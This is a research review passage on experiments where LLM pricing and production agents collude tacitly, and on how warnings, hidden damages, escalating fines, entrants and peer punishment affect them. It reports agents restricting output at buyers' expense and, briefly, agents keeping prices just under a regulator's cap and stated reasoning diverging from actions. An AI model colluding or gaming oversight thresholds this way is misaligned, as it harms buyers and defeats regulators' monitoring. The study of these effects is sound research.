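The table gives average prices over the last 50 rounds, the price-based collusion index, and the number of runs above the relevant Nash price. The entrant treatment has its own benchmarks because a third seller changes the market.

| Treatment | P1 price | P1 index | P1 runs above Nash | P2 price | P2 index | P2 runs above Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1.730 | 0.569 | 7 of 7 | 1.398 | −0.166 | 2 of 7 |
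| Warning | 1.582 | 0.242 | 6 of 7 | 1.453 | −0.044 | 4 of 7 |
| Damages | 1.508 | 0.080 | 3 of 7 | 1.432 | −0.091 | 2 of 7 |
| Random entrant | 1.325 | −0.367 | 0 of 7 | 1.290 | −0.571 | 0 of 7 |

Under damages, prices varied widely between P1 runs, which the average doesn't show. The deduction averaged 4.7 percent of profit over the last 50 rounds, but sellers who always charged the average price of 1.51 would have lost only about 0.2 percent. Some runs must have stayed well above the Nash price while others fell below it. Two runs at 1.73 and five with no overcharge would produce about the same average deduction. The damages may have lowered prices in most runs and left them high in a few.

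Garra concludes that damages work better than a warning. Damages did better on average, but Garra did not test the difference. If the two were equally effective, a split at least as uneven as six runs against three would occur about a quarter of the time.

The evidence that damages removed the effect of the prompt is also weak. The price gap between P1 and P2 was statistically significant without an intervention (p = 0.01) but not under the warning (p = 0.25) or damages (p = 0.48). With only seven runs per prompt, the test could easily miss a sizeable gap. The gap also narrowed partly because P2 prices rose, which does not help buyers.

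Other experiments with written instructions had very different results. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, told pairs of GPT-5-mini sellers to avoid collusion, and their average price fell from 57 percent above the competitive level to 29 percent below it. In the Cournot market of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, a written policy against collusion failed. An instruction to avoid collusion is more direct than a warning about a regulator, but the model may matter too. Anto and Vazquez, in *Oversight is Not Compliance*, tried several forms of oversight on three models and found that the most effective form differed from model to model, whereas Garra's ranking comes from DeepSeek-V3.1 alone.

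This result also comes from a single version of the damages rule. Garra chose the parameters to give a noticeable but not ruinous penalty and does not present them as optimal. The regulator knew the exact Nash price, which a real authority would have to estimate from uncertain data on costs and demand. It penalized any price above that level without requiring evidence that the sellers had coordinated. Harrington notes that firms colluding without direct communication are very difficult to prosecute.

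### A cost the agents did not mention

Garra searched the plans from the damages treatment for words such as "penalty", "fine" and "regulat" and found no clear sign that the agents had recognised the regulator. Most matches concerned lost sales or were accidental, such as the "fine" in "refine". In round 168, one agent attributed its low profit to a "severe penalty for being undercut". Being undercut by one cent costs about 0.5 at those prices, while the hidden deduction was about seven times as large. Undercutting might explain why profit fell from the previous round, but not why it was so low in general.

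The agent had enough information to notice the deduction. Multiplying the 42.7 units in its table by a margin of 0.70 gives 29.89, not 26.16. Garra's keyword search would miss an agent that did this calculation and wrote about an unexplained cost, so it cannot rule out that some did. Notes are an imperfect guide in any case. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, compared the stated reasoning of nine models with their pricing and found that the two can differ.

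The simplest explanation is that the agents followed the profit figures without working out what had changed them. An agent charging 1.73 would see its profit drop by about 5 in round 25, when the deductions began, although neither seller had changed its price. It could conclude that 1.73 had become less profitable and try a lower price. Some P1 agents described their aim as stable coordination around 1.47, as if they had reached the competitive price by cooperating.

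Language models can learn this way in simpler settings. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave five models a card game with four decks. Two decks paid more at first but less in the long run because of occasional penalties. Nobody told the models this, but all five, including DeepSeek-R1, chose the better decks more often than human players did.

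The pricing market is harder because the deduction responds slowly. If one seller cuts its price from 1.73 to 1.60 for a single round, its deduction falls by only about 0.3. Most of the immediate reward for the cut comes from customers who leave the rival. The agents may therefore have learned mainly that high prices had become less rewarding, and then undercut each other to win customers, as usual. This would also explain why their prices fell below 1.65, the best shared price under the rule.

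A random fine might not have had the same effect. At the prices of round 168, an agent facing the full penalty a quarter of the time would earn 29.9 in most rounds and about 15.3 in the others. The expected cost is the same, but the agent would have to infer it from irregular drops in profit. Real antitrust fines are rarer still. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) describes a well-established finding that people who learn from experience give rare events too little weight. If pricing agents do the same, occasional fines would achieve less than Garra's steady deduction.

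The experiment also does not settle whether a regulator should announce its rule, because no treatment both announced a penalty and applied it. The warning was about a penalty that did not exist, and the damages were charged without notice. Announcing the formula could make agents respond sooner, but it could also help them avoid the penalty. The probability of detection stays at 2 percent as long as the average index is below 0.2 and prices are steady, so two sellers that knew the formula could charge 1.56 and pay almost nothing.

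### The third seller

The random entrant had the largest effect on prices, but its index is not directly comparable with the others. With the entrant present, the Nash price for the two LLM sellers is 1.389 and their joint monopoly price is 1.563. These benchmarks are 0.174 apart, compared with 0.452 in the two-seller market, so the same price difference changes the index 2.6 times as much. The P1 sellers' index of −0.367 means they charged about 6 cents less than the Nash price. Without an intervention, the P2 sellers charged 7 cents less than their Nash price, yet their index was only −0.166.

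Ordinary competition explains much of the fall in prices. If the P1 sellers had stayed at the same point between the benchmarks, at an index of 0.569, their price would have dropped from 1.73 to 1.49 when the entrant arrived, but it dropped to 1.33. The remaining 16 cents may reflect a loss of coordination. The entrant never responded to the P1 sellers' prices, so they could not draw it into a shared high price, and they also stopped following each other's prices. But prices below the Nash level cost the sellers profit, so part of the drop may be poor pricing.

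Adding a seller does not always weaken collusion. Keppo and colleagues found that two sellers running a small version of DeepSeek-R1 charged 22 percent more than the competitive price, and three charged 36 percent more. Prices came close to the competitive level only with five sellers, who charged 3 percent more. When a single LLM seller faced a Q-learning program, which did not respond to its attempts to keep prices stable, the price was only 2 to 8 percent above the competitive level. In Lee and Park's experiments, by contrast, a third seller running the same model weakened collusion. The profit-based index fell from 0.98 to 0.36 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 0.56 to 0.27 for GPT-5.

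Garra's entrant added competition and did not cooperate, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. A third seller running DeepSeek-V3.1 would have helped, because it would have added competition but could still have cooperated.

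## Escalating fines against market division

Garra's agents received a penalty that nobody had announced, but in *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues told the sellers about the penalties. Each round, the sellers read whether they were in good standing, under review or subject to fines, and the fines rose if they did not change their behaviour. Each seller could make two products. Unlike Garra's penalty, the fines targeted market division, in which competitors avoid each other by specialising in different products.

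Severe market division occurred in 50 percent of runs without rules and 5.6 percent of runs with enforcement. A written policy against collusion made little difference. These results are good evidence that enforcement as a whole reduced specialisation, but much weaker evidence that fines work when a written policy does not, or that buyers paid less.

### How two sellers divide two products

Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, designed the market. It is a Cournot game, so sellers choose quantities. The price of each product depends on the total amount *Q* that both sellers make of it:

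$$P = 100 - \frac{Q}{2}$$

In the main version, product A costs the first seller 40 per unit and the second seller 50, and the costs are reversed for product B. Each seller can make up to 100 units per round across both products. The game lasts 50 rounds, but the agents do not know this. They cannot communicate, but they see recent results and their own notes.

At the Nash equilibrium, each seller makes 46.7 units of the product that costs it less to make and 26.7 of the other. Both products then sell for 63.33, and each seller earns 1,444 a round. If each seller instead makes 60 units of its lower-cost product and none of the other, both prices rise to 70, each seller earns 1,800 a round, and consumer surplus falls by a third.

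The aggressive action here is to enter the market for the rival's product. A seller that adds 20 units of that product earns an extra 200 in that round and cuts the rival's profit from 1,800 to 1,200. Under the grim trigger, two sellers could sustain the market division at any discount factor above 0.36.

Lin and colleagues paired copies of the same model, using six models from four companies. Many of the models divided the products, but only a few also restricted output at buyers' expense. In one run with GPT-4.1, each seller stopped selling the product that the other could make more cheaply. Consumer surplus was about 73 percent of the Nash level, which corresponds to roughly 62 units of each product at a price near 69. Another pair of GPT-4.1 agents divided the products when their costs were 49 and 50.

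Lin and colleagues infer that the agents stayed out of each other's product because they expected retaliation. Some of the agents' notes support this, such as a GPT-4.1 agent's reminder to watch for "sudden retaliation/expansion in A". But the researchers did not force a seller to re-enter, so they could not observe whether its rival would retaliate. Their prompt also suggested that making little or none of a product might be justified, especially if it was expensive to make.

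A seller can also withdraw from a market as an ordinary response to competition. The higher-cost seller does best by making only 7.5 units when its rival makes 85, and none when its rival makes 100. One GPT-4.1 agent said it left a market because supply had pushed the price below the agent's cost. Specialisation is therefore a sign of collusion only if the sellers also hold back output.

### Measuring specialisation from 0 to 4

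Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used two measures. The first is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the sellers' squared market shares in a product. With two sellers, it runs from 0.5, when they sell equal amounts, to 1, when one sells everything. The second is the coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation of a seller's two quantities divided by their average. It is 0 if the seller makes equal amounts of both products and 1 if it makes only one.

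Some specialisation is normal because the sellers' costs differ. At the Nash equilibrium the HHI is 0.537 and the CV is 0.273. The researchers therefore measured the excess over these values:

$$\text{excess} = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{Nash}}{\text{Nash}}$$

They combined the two excesses into a collusion tier, using the more specialised seller's CV.

| Tier | Label | Condition |
|---|---|---|
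| 0 | No evidence | Neither excess is above 0 |
| 1 | Mild | Either excess is above 0 |
| 2 | Moderate | CV excess above 0.25, or HHI excess above 0.15 |
| 3 | Strong | CV excess above 0.75, or HHI excess above 0.50, or both above 0.50 and 0.30 respectively |
| 4 | Severe | CV excess above 1.50, or HHI excess above 0.80, or both above 1.0 and 0.50 respectively |

At the Nash equilibrium, a seller puts 64 percent of its output into its cheaper product. A run counts as severe if either seller puts more than 84 percent into one product, whatever the price.

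### A written policy and an enforcement ladder

The experiment used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model played against a copy of itself and against each of the other two, which gives six pairings. Each pairing played 15 runs under each of three regimes, for 90 runs per regime.

In the first regime, the agents only had instructions to maximise long-run profit. In the second, every prompt also contained a fixed policy that prohibited coordinating output, restricting it to raise prices, and specialising in some products while leaving others to competitors. The policy warned that the market might be monitored, but sellers faced no consequences for breaking it.

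The third regime added automatic enforcement. One program checked the public results for four signals: sellers changing their quantities together, quantities that stayed unusually similar, high concentration and high specialisation. A second program then moved the seller up or down a ladder of sanctions:

- A warning put the seller under review but cost it nothing.
- Fines took 35 percent of the seller's profit for the round, then 75 percent, then 100 percent if the violations continued. The minimum fine was $200.
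- Suspension removed the seller from the market for a fixed time, for example five rounds.

A seller could also earn a credit through two consecutive rounds of recovery, which lowered its fine by one level. Credits lost value over time, and a seller could not obtain relief while market concentration was above an HHI of 0.65. Sanctions that become harsher with repeated violations are a common proposal for AI agents. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, suggest that a regulator could raise the penalty, restrict the agent's capabilities or exclude it for longer.

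The fines were large compared with the gain from dividing the market. A perfect split earns each seller 356 more per round than the Nash equilibrium. A 35 percent fine on a profit of 1,800 is 630, so it would remove the gain if sellers paid it in at least 56 percent of rounds. A 100 percent fine would do so in only 20 percent of rounds. Because the fines penalize cooperation, in theory they should push sellers to compete on each other's products.

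A notice in each round's prompt announced the sanctions to the agents. It listed the conduct under observation, the seller's own status, its rival's status and how to recover. For a fined seller, it also gave the current penalty rate, the latest fine and the total paid. The sample notices do not give the full schedule of fines in advance.

### Results in 90 runs per regime

The average tier was 3.10 without rules, 3.02 with the written policy and 1.82 with enforcement. Severe division occurred in 50, 44.4 and 5.6 percent of runs, respectively. No run reached tier 0, but this is a demanding standard because any excess puts a run in tier 1.

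Without rules, the more specialised seller put an average of about 82 percent of its output into one product. With enforcement, the average was 67 percent, close to the Nash share of 64 percent.

| Sellers | No rules | Written policy | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Grok-4 Fast | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| Two GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Two Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.60 | 3.47 | 1.87 |
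| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4 Fast | 3.13 | 3.20 | 1.93 |
| Grok-4 Fast and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 2.73 | 1.60 |

Enforcement lowered the average tier in all six pairings. If enforcement had no effect and the pairings were independent, all six averages would move in the same direction about 3 percent of the time. The pairings are not fully independent because they use only three models, but the drop is also large within each pairing.

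The written policy lowered the tier by 0.80 for two Grok sellers and raised it by 0.67 for two GPT-5 Mini sellers. Tiers typically varied by about one from run to run, so with 15 runs per regime the increase for GPT-5 Mini could be due to chance. But the policy clearly did not make GPT-5 Mini diversify.

Over the 90 runs with enforcement, the program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. It requested suspension another 244 times, but its rules blocked these requests because the suspected coordination had not lasted long enough. Nine runs had no sanctions. Sellers could regain good standing with or without credits. They earned only 30 credits and used 24, so the credits probably contributed little.

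### Specialisation and the price buyers pay

The program fined sellers for concentration and specialisation, told them to diversify, and then scored the result on the same two measures. The lower tiers show that enforcement changed the conduct it targeted, but Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues report neither prices nor consumer surplus, so the results do not establish that prices fell.

The difference matters because a run can fall in the worst tier, severe collusion, even when buyers do well. According to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, the agents in Lin and colleagues' original experiments often settled near 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. If the two sellers favor opposite products in this way, the total supply of each product is 85 units and its price is 57.50, below the Nash price of 63.33. Compared with the Nash equilibrium, consumer surplus is a third higher and the sellers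 earn slightly less.

The tier can also miss collusion. Suppose both sellers keep the Nash proportions but cut output until only 60 units of each product reach the market. The price is then 70, as in a perfect split, and each seller earns about 1,582. This is less than the 1,800 from dividing the products but more than the Nash profit. The tier is still 0, so sellers who learned to avoid fines for specialisation could restrict output instead. The published score would not detect this, though the signals for coordinated changes and similar quantities might.

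One printed notice, from a run between two GPT-5 Mini agents, shows that a seller had paid $3,028.20 in fines, including $1,442 in the latest one. These sums match fines of 35, 75 and 100 percent of profit in three rounds with a profit of $1,442 each. That is just below the Nash profit of 1,444, so the seller was fined at every level while earning no more than it would have under ordinary competition.

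Average total profit per run fell from 79,829 without rules to 66,815 with enforcement, a drop of about 13,000. Even if every fine had been 1,800, fines would explain only about 8,500 of the drop. Sellers must also have earned less before fines, either because prices were lower, which would have helped buyers, or because sellers made more of the product that was expensive for them to produce, which would not have.

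The paper also reports a "profit excess" of 26.6 without rules and 22.1 with enforcement. These numbers are the profit from a whole run divided by the sellers' joint Nash profit in a single round, minus 1, so they do not show whether the sellers without rules earned more than competing sellers would have.

### Did the fines work, or the notices?

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that "declarative prohibitions do not reliably bind under optimisation pressure", while enforceable consequences can change behaviour. But the agents also received more information under enforcement. The written policy was the same in every round and gave sellers no feedback, whereas the enforcement notices gave each seller its current status and a specific instruction to diversify, which was also the way to lower its collusion tier.

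Fines were fairly rare. One printed notice is from round 25, so if every run lasted at least that long, the sellers made at least 4,500 decisions and were fined for fewer than one in ten. This could be because the fines deterred them or because the notices themselves were persuasive. The GPT-5 Mini seller that had paid $3,028.20 was last fined in round 11, but in round 25 it still received a notice that penalties were being applied.

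Adding one regime with notices but no deductions, and another with deductions but no notices, would separate these effects. To choose the final rules, the researchers ran a small set of tests that varied how prominent the fines were, when sellers earned credits, how many credits they could have and how long a fine level lasted. The outcomes of these tests are not in the results section or the appendices.

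The fines also had the advantage of being tuned. The researchers tried several sets of rules, discarded those that failed to reduce severe division, and checked the best on a second family of models. They then fixed the rules and collected new runs for the published results, which guards against choosing a set that did well only by chance. They did not describe a similar search for the best written policy, so the experiment compares tuned enforcement with a single untuned policy.

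Studies that separated the effect of warnings from that of financial penalties reached different results. Garra found that a warning alone lowered DeepSeek's prices and that unannounced damages lowered them further. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) describes 20 runs of the standard pricing market with a small DeepSeek reasoning model. When another copy of the model acted as a "warden" and imposed fines, the profit-based collusion index fell only from 0.44 to 0.39, well within the margin of error. The effect may have been weak because the fines were small, usually a few percent of profit, compared with 35 to 100 percent in the Cournot market.

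Telling the same DeepSeek model that its behaviour would be monitored lowered the index to 0.28, but instructing it to avoid collusion unexpectedly raised the average price from 1.67 to 1.90. Prices were now too high to be as profitable for the sellers, so both buyers and sellers were worse off. A similar instruction to avoid collusion worked better with GPT-5.4.

GPT-5 Mini provides the clearest evidence that a written instruction can work. In Keppo and colleagues' price-setting market, an instruction to avoid collusion lowered its prices almost to cost. The researchers ran each version only five times, but the drop was far larger than the variation between runs.

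The type of market may explain why the policy against market division did not have this effect. A seller can avoid colluding on price by charging less. To avoid dividing the market, it must make a product that its rival can make more cheaply, but the same policy also required it to maximise its own profit. These two requirements conflict if the rival is already making large amounts of that product.

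The effect of sanctions may also depend on the setting. Grok-4 Fast had the lowest average tier under enforcement, but in the simulated town in *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026), Grok agents did not change their behaviour after being punished for crimes. Most of those sanctions went to a single agent whose prompt had encouraged it to commit crimes.

Sellers might also adapt to a fixed threshold. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues identify this risk. Anto and Vazquez found an example in a pricing game with a regulator, where GPT-5.4 mini kept its price just below the cap. In the Cournot market, the average HHI under enforcement was about 0.63, slightly below the 0.65 limit for relief from sanctions. The average alone cannot show whether sellers were aiming for that limit, and the printed notices did not reveal the limit.

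## Paying to punish in public goods and donation games

A program imposed the fines in the Cournot market, and no seller gave up profit to impose them. In the games below, a player must give up some of its own payoff to reduce another's. These games also have no buyers, so cooperation benefits everyone whose payoff counts.

People in such games often pay to punish, and their groups cooperate far more as a result. Groups of language-model agents have mostly not shown this effect, and in several experiments the option to punish left them worse off. Punishment worked better where researchers wrote the punishing strategies into the prompts or put one agent in charge of it.

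### The public goods game and the human benchmark

In the usual version of the public goods game, four players receive 20 tokens each round and decide how many to put into a common pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 to each player, so player *i* earns

$$\pi_i = 20 - c_i + 0.4 \sum_j c_j$$

where *c<sub>i</sub>* is that player's contribution. A contributed token brings the group 1.6 tokens but returns only 0.4 to the player who gave it. If all four give everything, each earns 32, and if nobody gives, each earns 20. A free rider, who gives nothing while the other three give everything, earns 44 and leaves them with 24 each.

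After contributing, players can punish each other, typically by spending 1 token to remove 3 from another player. A free rider gains 12 tokens by keeping all 20, so spending 4 tokens on punishment cancels the gain and spending a fifth turns it into a loss. If the free rider then starts to contribute in full, each of the others earns 8 more tokens per round. A player who bears the whole cost of punishment can therefore still profit if the punishment works and enough rounds remain.

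Each player would still rather let somebody else pay to punish, which economists call the second-order free-rider problem. If all players care only about their own tokens and know when the game ends, nobody will pay to punish in the last round, so the threat of punishment fails there and then in each earlier round, as the threat of retaliation does in a pricing game.

Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter showed that people behave differently. Without punishment, people first contribute about half their tokens, then give less as the game goes on. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) takes a human benchmark from Fehr and Gächter's 2002 experiment and a later experiment by Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter. In that benchmark, people contributed 3.0 tokens in the final round without punishment and 15.2 with it.

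### Agents with no record of their penalties

Teo ran the same game with copies of Qwen 2.5, an open model from Alibaba, in groups of four for ten rounds. The models came in six sizes, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The table shows average contributions in the final round. The last column shows how much more punishment a player received for each extra token it contributed, so a positive number means the agents punished generous players more.

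| Players | Without punishment | With punishment | Change | Extra punishment per token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.0 | 15.2 | about +12 | |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 | 0.07 |
| 1.5B | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 | 0.62 |
| 3B | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 | −0.01 |
| 7B | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 | 0.54 |
| 14B | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 | 0.41 |
| 32B | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 | −0.25 |

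With punishment, contributions fell slightly at every model size. The agents had less room to improve than people did, since even the model that contributed least gave 8 tokens without the threat of punishment. The 7B model gave as much without punishment as people gave with it.

Teo explains the agents' play with level-k theory, which ranks players by how many steps ahead they think. A level-0 player ignores the others, a level-1 player responds to level-0 players, and so on. Teo argues that a model picks a level according to the type of game, as it learned to do in training, and then keeps that level instead of revising its expectations each round. Such a player would have little reason to change how it plays after being punished. In the games without punishment, the agents' contributions stayed flat or rose on average at every size, whereas people's fell by 0.91 tokens per round.

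The prompts in Teo's appendix suggest a simpler explanation for the punishment result. None of the contribution prompts mentions that punishment will follow, while people in human versions of these experiments know about it when they decide. The history in the prompts lists contributions and earnings but no penalties, so the only sign of punishment might have been lower earnings than expected.

The same gap affects Teo's evidence on retaliation. Punishment received in one round barely predicted punishment dealt in the next, with correlations between −0.13 and 0.12. But the prompt that offers punishment shows only the current round's contributions, so agents had no record of earlier penalties and could hardly retaliate for them.

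The 1.5B, 7B and 14B models also punished high contributors more than low ones, which gives players a reason to contribute less. Herrmann and colleagues found similar antisocial punishment in some human societies, where it can be revenge by free riders. Revenge cannot explain it in the 1.5B and 14B models, which already punished generous players in the first round. Only the 32B model clearly directed punishment at low contributors, but its contributions still did not rise.

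Renaming the penalty changed contributions about as much as adding it did. The table shows results from a version that called the penalty a deduction. When Teo called it a fee instead, the 7B model's final contribution rose from 13.6 to 16.0, slightly above the level without punishment, while the 14B model's fell from 10.3 to 7.7. Teo gives no margins of error for these averages, so the small declines in the table are weak evidence that punishment lowers contributions, but better evidence that it did not raise them nearly as much as it does among humans.

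*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) reports larger declines in nearly the same game. Final contributions fell in four of the nine open models that allowed a comparison, by up to 53 percent of the 20-point endowment. Models that spent more on punishment tended to have larger declines (rank correlation −0.84). Two models never bought punishment, and their contributions did not change.

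The correlation does not show which came first, because agents might punish more when contributions are already falling. Punishment also had little room to raise contributions for four of the eleven models with complete data, which gave at least 97 percent of their endowment in the final round without it.

These were mostly small models, and leading ones may behave differently. But even if a model knows the human result, its agents may not reproduce it. *Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) asked eight recent models to predict the direction of the effect in 30 classic social experiments, then had the same models play the participants. The best model, GLM-5.3, predicted the direction correctly 92 percent of the time and reproduced it 66 percent of the time. Adding its own prediction to the prompt made no significant difference.

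### Which models will pay to punish

Peer punishment needs players who are willing to pay for it. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested whether language models are willing, using one-off games with 100 trials each. It compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering.

In one game, the model gave its partner 50 points and received nothing in return. In a second game, another participant took points from a third. In both, the model could spend 6 points to remove 30 from the offender. GPT-4o punished in 13 trials of the first game and 98 of the second, while OpenAI's reasoning model o1 punished in 4 and 59. Google's reasoning model also punished less than its non-reasoning counterpart in both games. The results for DeepSeek and Claude were mixed. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 punished less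 often than the non-reasoning V3 in the first game, but punished in all 100 trials of the second.

Spending 6 points to punish in a single encounter earns nothing back, so a model that calculates its own payoff should decline. o1's low punishment rates therefore do not show that it would refuse to punish in a long game, where punishing might increase its payoff.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied a longer game with seven agents and 15 rounds. Each round, every agent joined either a group that allowed sanctions or one that did not. Members of the group with sanctions received 20 extra tokens. They could spend 1 token to remove 3 from another member or to give that member 1, and they kept any tokens they did not spend.

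In the human experiment that inspired this design, people punished 1.66 times for every reward. Every model rewarded more often than it punished, with 0 to 0.88 punishments per reward. Some groups still cooperated as well as people did. Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, compared with 18.3 for people, and punished only about 6 times for every 100 rewards. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4 tokens and chose the sanctioning group only 28 percent of the time.

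Rewards at this rate move tokens from one agent to another, while each token spent on punishment destroys four in total, so the models' preference for rewards lost the group fewer tokens. It is unclear whether the possibility of punishment kept contributions high, because every version of the game offered a sanctioning group. The prompt also told agents that they were in a "public goods game". *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) points out that a model is likely to recognise this phrase from its training data. Some of the cooperation may therefore have been recall of that data.

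Agents also leave out peer punishment when they write the rules themselves. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents deliberated over rules for three simulated environments, in 30 runs altogether. They proposed many penalties, but an overseer or the software would administer all of them. None of their rules required an agent to give up its own resources to punish another, although rules from a separate evolutionary search did.

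### When punishment costs more than it protects

Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, placed four different models in a ten-round public goods game with punishment and let some groups broadcast a one-word message before each round. Communication raised the contribution rate from 48 to 71 percent, but average earnings fell from 184.4 to 127.5 tokens.

Players who never contribute or punish earn 200 tokens over ten rounds, and contributions can only raise the group's average earnings. The groups that communicated must therefore have lost at least 72 tokens per player to punishment. Madmoun and Lahlou attribute the loss to agents that promised to cooperate and then became targets of exploitation and punishment.

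A second version multiplied the pot by 4 instead of 1.6. With four players, each player then gets back a full token for every token they contribute, so they no longer gain from free riding. Communication brought contributions to 100 percent, and earnings rose slightly, from 457.9 to 480.0.

Madmoun and Lahlou also tested whether practice would help. Some agents first played short prisoner's dilemmas and a public goods game without punishment, and received written lessons from Claude Opus 4.1 after each. They earned 153.6 tokens in the final game, compared with 211.7 for agents without this training. One agent cited the lessons as a reason to defect from the first round, although the new game was longer and allowed punishment. When the researchers kept the practice games but replaced the lessons with neutral remarks, earnings rose to 251.1. The option to punish did not offset the effect of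 lessons that led agents to expect defection. Every group in these experiments could punish, so the results do not show how the agents would have done without that option.

### Strategies assigned in the prompt

Peer punishment succeeded most clearly among agents that did not choose their own strategies. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues, 2025) used the diner's dilemma, in which a group agrees to split a restaurant bill equally. Everyone prefers the expensive meal, but the group does better if everyone orders the cheap one.

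Eight agents running Llama 3 70B ate at two tables of four for ten rounds. The prompt assigned each agent one of four strategies:

- A cooperator-punisher orders the cheap meal and punishes anyone who does not.
- An easy-going cooperator orders the cheap meal and never punishes.
- A moralist orders the cheap meal and punishes both defectors and those who fail to punish them.
- A reluctant cooperator orders the expensive meal until someone punishes it, then cooperates for good.

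Agents gave up 1 point to punish. When the penalty was 6 points, moralists took over one simulated population, and moralists and cooperator-punishers displaced the reluctant cooperators in another. A penalty of 3 points also removed the reluctant cooperators from both populations. When the researchers let the model choose the penalty, reluctant cooperators took over, apparently because the penalties it chose were too small.

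The spread of strategies came from a formula. After each round, an agent compared its payoff with that of a randomly chosen agent and copied the other's strategy with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\pi_B-\pi_A)}}$$

where π<sub>A</sub> is its own payoff and π<sub>B</sub> the other's. An agent that is 3 points behind switches 95 percent of the time, and one that is 6 points behind almost always does. The language model's task was to apply its assigned strategy, which it did without error when ordering. The link between a penalty and better behaviour was also part of the assignment, because the prompt told reluctant cooperators to reform once punished. The experiment shows that a model can carry out a punishing strategy reliably, but not that it would adopt one or learn from a penalty. Each combination of population and penalty also had only one simulation.

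### Strategies that agents wrote themselves

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) let the agents write their own strategies. In their donor game, one agent decides how much of its resources to give to another, who receives twice that amount. Agents never meet the same partner again, but a donor sees how the recipient treated its previous partner. After 12 rounds, the richer half of the 12 agents survives, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. This continues for ten generations.

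In a second version, a donor could spend some of its resources to destroy twice as much of the recipient's. With this option, agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with more resources on average, and those running Gemini 1.5 Flash ended with much less. The average for GPT-4o agents changed little. Gemini agents punished in 14.29 percent of encounters, GPT-4o agents in 1.65 percent and Claude agents in 0.06 percent.

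With five runs per model, Claude's rate corresponds to about four punishments in roughly 7,200 encounters. So few penalties can't have disciplined many free riders. The improvement may have come from the threat of punishment, since the prompt warned agents that others might punish them, or from chance. Without punishment, Claude's three successful runs began with average donations of 50 to 54 percent, and its two failed runs began with 44 and 47 percent, so a slightly more generous first generation could have produced the same improvement.

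Gemini's losses are easier to understand. Punishment destroys resources on both sides, and resources lost early cannot be donated and doubled later.

### One agent in charge of punishment

When a single player is responsible for punishment, that player isn't tempted to leave it to others. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents played a public goods game for 20 rounds, with one agent serving as manager. The manager could spend up to 10 of its own tokens per round on punishment, and each token spent removed 3 from a worker. A worker gained 13.6 tokens by contributing nothing, so the manager could make free riding unprofitable for two workers at once.

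In groups of Grok 3 agents, the share of decisions with a positive contribution rose from 16 to 100 percent under a manager. Punishment may have added little to this, because the agents in those groups could also talk to each other, and talking without a manager raised Grok's rate from 4.5 to 95 percent.

Mixed groups provide a better comparison because they could talk in both conditions. Each contained five of the six models in the study. Without an elected manager, cooperation was 9 to 19.5 percentage points lower in every mix that included Qwen Plus, a model that contributed nothing in groups made up only of Qwen Plus agents. In the one mix without Qwen Plus, it was only 0.5 points lower. The manager mattered mainly when the group included a persistent free rider. Managers could also give rewards, so the difference does not measure the effect of punishment alone. The cooperation measure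 was also coarse, since it counted even a contribution of one token.

### From the common pot to the market

The reluctance to pay for punishment applies only partly to pricing, because answering a price cut can be profitable. In the standard market with two sellers and two prices, matching a rival's cut immediately raises a seller's profit, so there is no second-order free-rider problem. A price war that goes below the most profitable reply is more like paying to punish, since the seller that starts it gives up profit. The untrained models that Tran and Yu tested almost never chose such a price war.

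A price cut also punishes less selectively than a token spent in a public goods game, which reduces the payoff of one chosen player. A low price takes customers from every competitor, so in a market with three or more sellers, retaliation hurts those that kept their prices high as well as the one that undercut them. Findings from public goods games about whom agents choose to punish therefore do not carry over to such a market.

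The agents' lack of response in Teo's experiment is a poor guide to price wars as well. Pricing agents see the rival's prices in their table, so they can connect a loss with their own earlier price cut. Garra's hidden damages are more like Teo's penalties, yet prices were lower after them. An agent may be able to learn from its earnings without knowing it was penalized, if the earnings it sees include the penalty.

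The results with assigned strategies apply most directly to pricing. A firm can write a retaliation rule into its agent's prompt, as Warnakulasuriya and colleagues did, and Tran and Yu's Qwen3-8B sellers followed such a rule when told to. If firms then copied the instructions of more profitable competitors, as in the imitation formula, retaliation could spread even if no model had devised it.

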